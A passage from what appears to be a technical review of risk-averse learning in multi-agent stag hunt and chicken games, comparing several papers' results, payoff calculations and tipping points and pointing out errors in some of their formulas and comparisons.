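In the paper's formula, a larger τ means more risk aversion, but in its discussion of the experiments, a smaller τ does. The results fit the discussion better. Under the formula, agents with τ = 0.005 would be almost risk-neutral and should have chosen stags, as the risk-neutral comparison methods did.

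Gonzales and colleagues call the hare outcome risk-dominant, but with these payoffs neither equilibrium is. An agent that deviates alone from either equilibrium loses 2, so the tipping point is exactly one half. With the entropic score, it becomes 1/(1 + e^(2β)), which is above one half for every negative β and reaches 0.73 at β = −0.5. Even slight risk aversion therefore breaks the tie in favour of the hare. The experiment is reasonable evidence that risk aversion changes the outcome, though it used only one training seed. It can't explain why risk-neutral learners choose the hare in other stag hunts, because the risk-neutral learners in this experiment didn't choose it.

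### When the safer equilibrium is worth having

If partners will still hunt the stag less than two-thirds of the time after training, an agent that has learned to hunt hares has learned the right policy.

The lower the payoff for hunting stag alone, the more reliable the partner has to be. With the usual payoffs, the partner can fail in up to a third of rounds before hunting hare becomes the better choice. If a lone stag hunter gets −100, the limit is 1%.

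Gonzales and colleagues tested trained agents with a partner that sometimes made a fixed move instead of following its policy. As these interruptions became more frequent, the hare agents kept most of their return, while the stag agents quickly lost theirs. However, the comparison uses the share of its own undisturbed return that each agent keeps, which favours agents whose return was low to begin with. In the matrix game, if the partner departs from its usual action 20% of the time, an agent's return falls from 4 to 3.2 in a stag pair and rises from 2 to 2.2 in a hare pair. The stag agent keeps 80% of its return and the hare agent 110%, but the stag agent still earns more. With starting returns of 60 and 20, a stag pair would have to lose two-thirds of its return to fall to the hare pair's starting level.

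The same test on Overcooked, a game in which two agents prepare and deliver soup, is more convincing because the risk-averse and risk-neutral agents initially earned similar returns. When the partner made a fixed move 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60% to 80% of their return, while risk-neutral agents kept less than 40%. Moderately risk-averse agents also earned two to three times as much as unfamiliar partners trained with a Nash-based method. But both agents receive the same reward for a delivery, so this gap probably comes from the bonuses for intermediate steps and does not show that the pair delivered more soup.

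#### Populations that avoid variance

In *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems*, Slumbers, Mguni and colleagues (2022) train populations of policies instead of a single pair. Each new policy learns to respond to a mixture of the earlier ones. In the risk-averse version, each new policy is trained to maximise average reward minus a multiple of the reward's variance, on the assumption that its partners take every action with at least a small probability.

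They adapted a grid game from Peysakhovich and Lerer, in which a plant pays 2, a joint stag catch pays each agent 5 and meeting the stag alone costs 2. These are the average counts when agents from the same population play together:

| Training method | Stags caught | Times hurt by the stag | Plants gathered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 28.8 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Nash mixture | 28.1 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| Risk-averse | 0.5 | 5.7 | 19.9 |

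All five methods that maximised expected reward learned to catch stags, so this is another case where ordinary learners don't end up at the safer equilibrium. One could not have predicted this from the payoffs alone. In a single-step version, hunting the stag beats gathering only if the partner joins in more than 57% of the time. The grid may make cooperation easier because the stag walks towards the nearest agent, so two agents that stay close together can catch it when it arrives.

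When the risk-averse agents played among themselves, the stag hurt them more often than it hurt the self-play agents, and the rewards imply that the Nash population earned more than four times as much. Caution helped when Slumbers and colleagues paired the two populations. The Nash-trained agents were hurt many times because they kept trying to hunt the stag with partners that would not help, while the risk-averse agents went on gathering plants.

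In a driving task, risk aversion helped even among agents trained together. Two cars approach from opposite directions, each behind slow traffic, and crash if both overtake at the wrong moment. Over 50 test episodes, the risk-averse cars averaged 5.5 crashes, and the others averaged between 38.5 and 43. The risk-averse cars also had the highest average reward, 4.4 against at most 1.6. The simple version of this task is a game of chicken, not a stag hunt. Both drivers get 5 for staying in lane, a lone overtaker gets 20 while the other driver gets 0, and two overtakers lose 50 each. Staying in lane together is not an equilibrium for risk-neutral drivers, because each would gain by overtaking. But if the other driver overtakes 1% of the time, a driver that penalizes variance with a weight above about 0.3 prefers to stay in lane.

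### Caution that outlasts its reason

Partners that learn together are unreliable mainly because they are exploring, and exploration usually fades. Learners can respond to this temporary noise as if their partner had changed permanently. Matignon and colleagues described this problem, and *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the stag hunt, where it can make agents lose the stag equilibrium after they have found it. The paper's formula for the decline approaches the tipping point but never crosses it, so random fluctuation has to push the agents past it.

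The agents in the model estimate how often the partner cooperates by moving the estimate a fraction α of the way toward each new observation. Suppose the partner hunts the stag 90% of the time and the estimate is correct. With α = 0.2, the estimate falls to 0.58, below the tipping point of 0.67, if the partner hunts hare twice in a row. With α = 0.05, it takes six times in a row, which is extremely rare. Risk aversion makes the misreading more harmful, because an agent with β = −0.5 has a tipping point of 0.88, and even with α = 0.05 a single hare lowers the estimate to 0.855.

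Ganguly and colleagues prove a similar result for a score that subtracts k times the standard deviation from the stag's average reward. Any positive k raises the tipping point. With the payoffs from Gonzales and colleagues' grid game and k = 0.2, it rises from 0.50 to about 0.60. (Their published formula gives a smaller increase because it divides by the gap between the stag's two payoffs, which does not follow from the definition of the score. The direction is right.)

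Their own method keeps the rewards unchanged and makes smaller updates when the partner is hard to predict. They report that it kept cooperation near 100% under heavy partner noise, where risk-neutral and prosocial learners lost it, although it failed when partners changed extremely fast. It is meant to preserve cooperation the agents have already found. Smaller updates in the same direction would not lead two agents from random play to hunting the stag.

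If the agents have already settled on hunting hares, better estimates don't help either. The original reason for caution is gone, but their caution has left each agent with a partner that reliably hunts hares, which is a new reason to avoid the stag.

Caution also does harm when the partner is new. A hare hunter that meets a committed stag hunter earns 3 instead of 4, while the stag hunter earns 0 instead of 4. Tests that measure only the cautious agent's reward won't show the partner's larger loss. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018) addresses this problem by training an agent partly on observations of the group it will join. On an 8 × 8 grid, pairs of independent learners never found the stag equilibrium, but agents trained this way with a moderate amount of data often learned to hunt stag with partners that already did.

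### Conditions that favour each equilibrium

The safer equilibrium is the better choice when partners will keep making mistakes, when a failed attempt at the higher-reward equilibrium brings a large penalty, or when an agent has to act with strangers before it can learn anything about them. The higher-reward equilibrium is worth pursuing when the agents will work with the partners they trained with, exploration stops after training, and the penalty for a failed attempt is small compared with the gain from many rounds of higher reward.

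An agent that sees its partner's actions can sometimes get both safety and the higher payoff from hunting the stag. It can hunt the hare in the first round and then copy whatever its partner did in the previous round. With a committed stag hunter, it gives up 1 point in the first round and earns 4 in each round after that. With a committed hare hunter, it never hunts the stag alone. But if both agents follow this rule, each sees the other hunt the hare in the first round, so they hunt hares forever.
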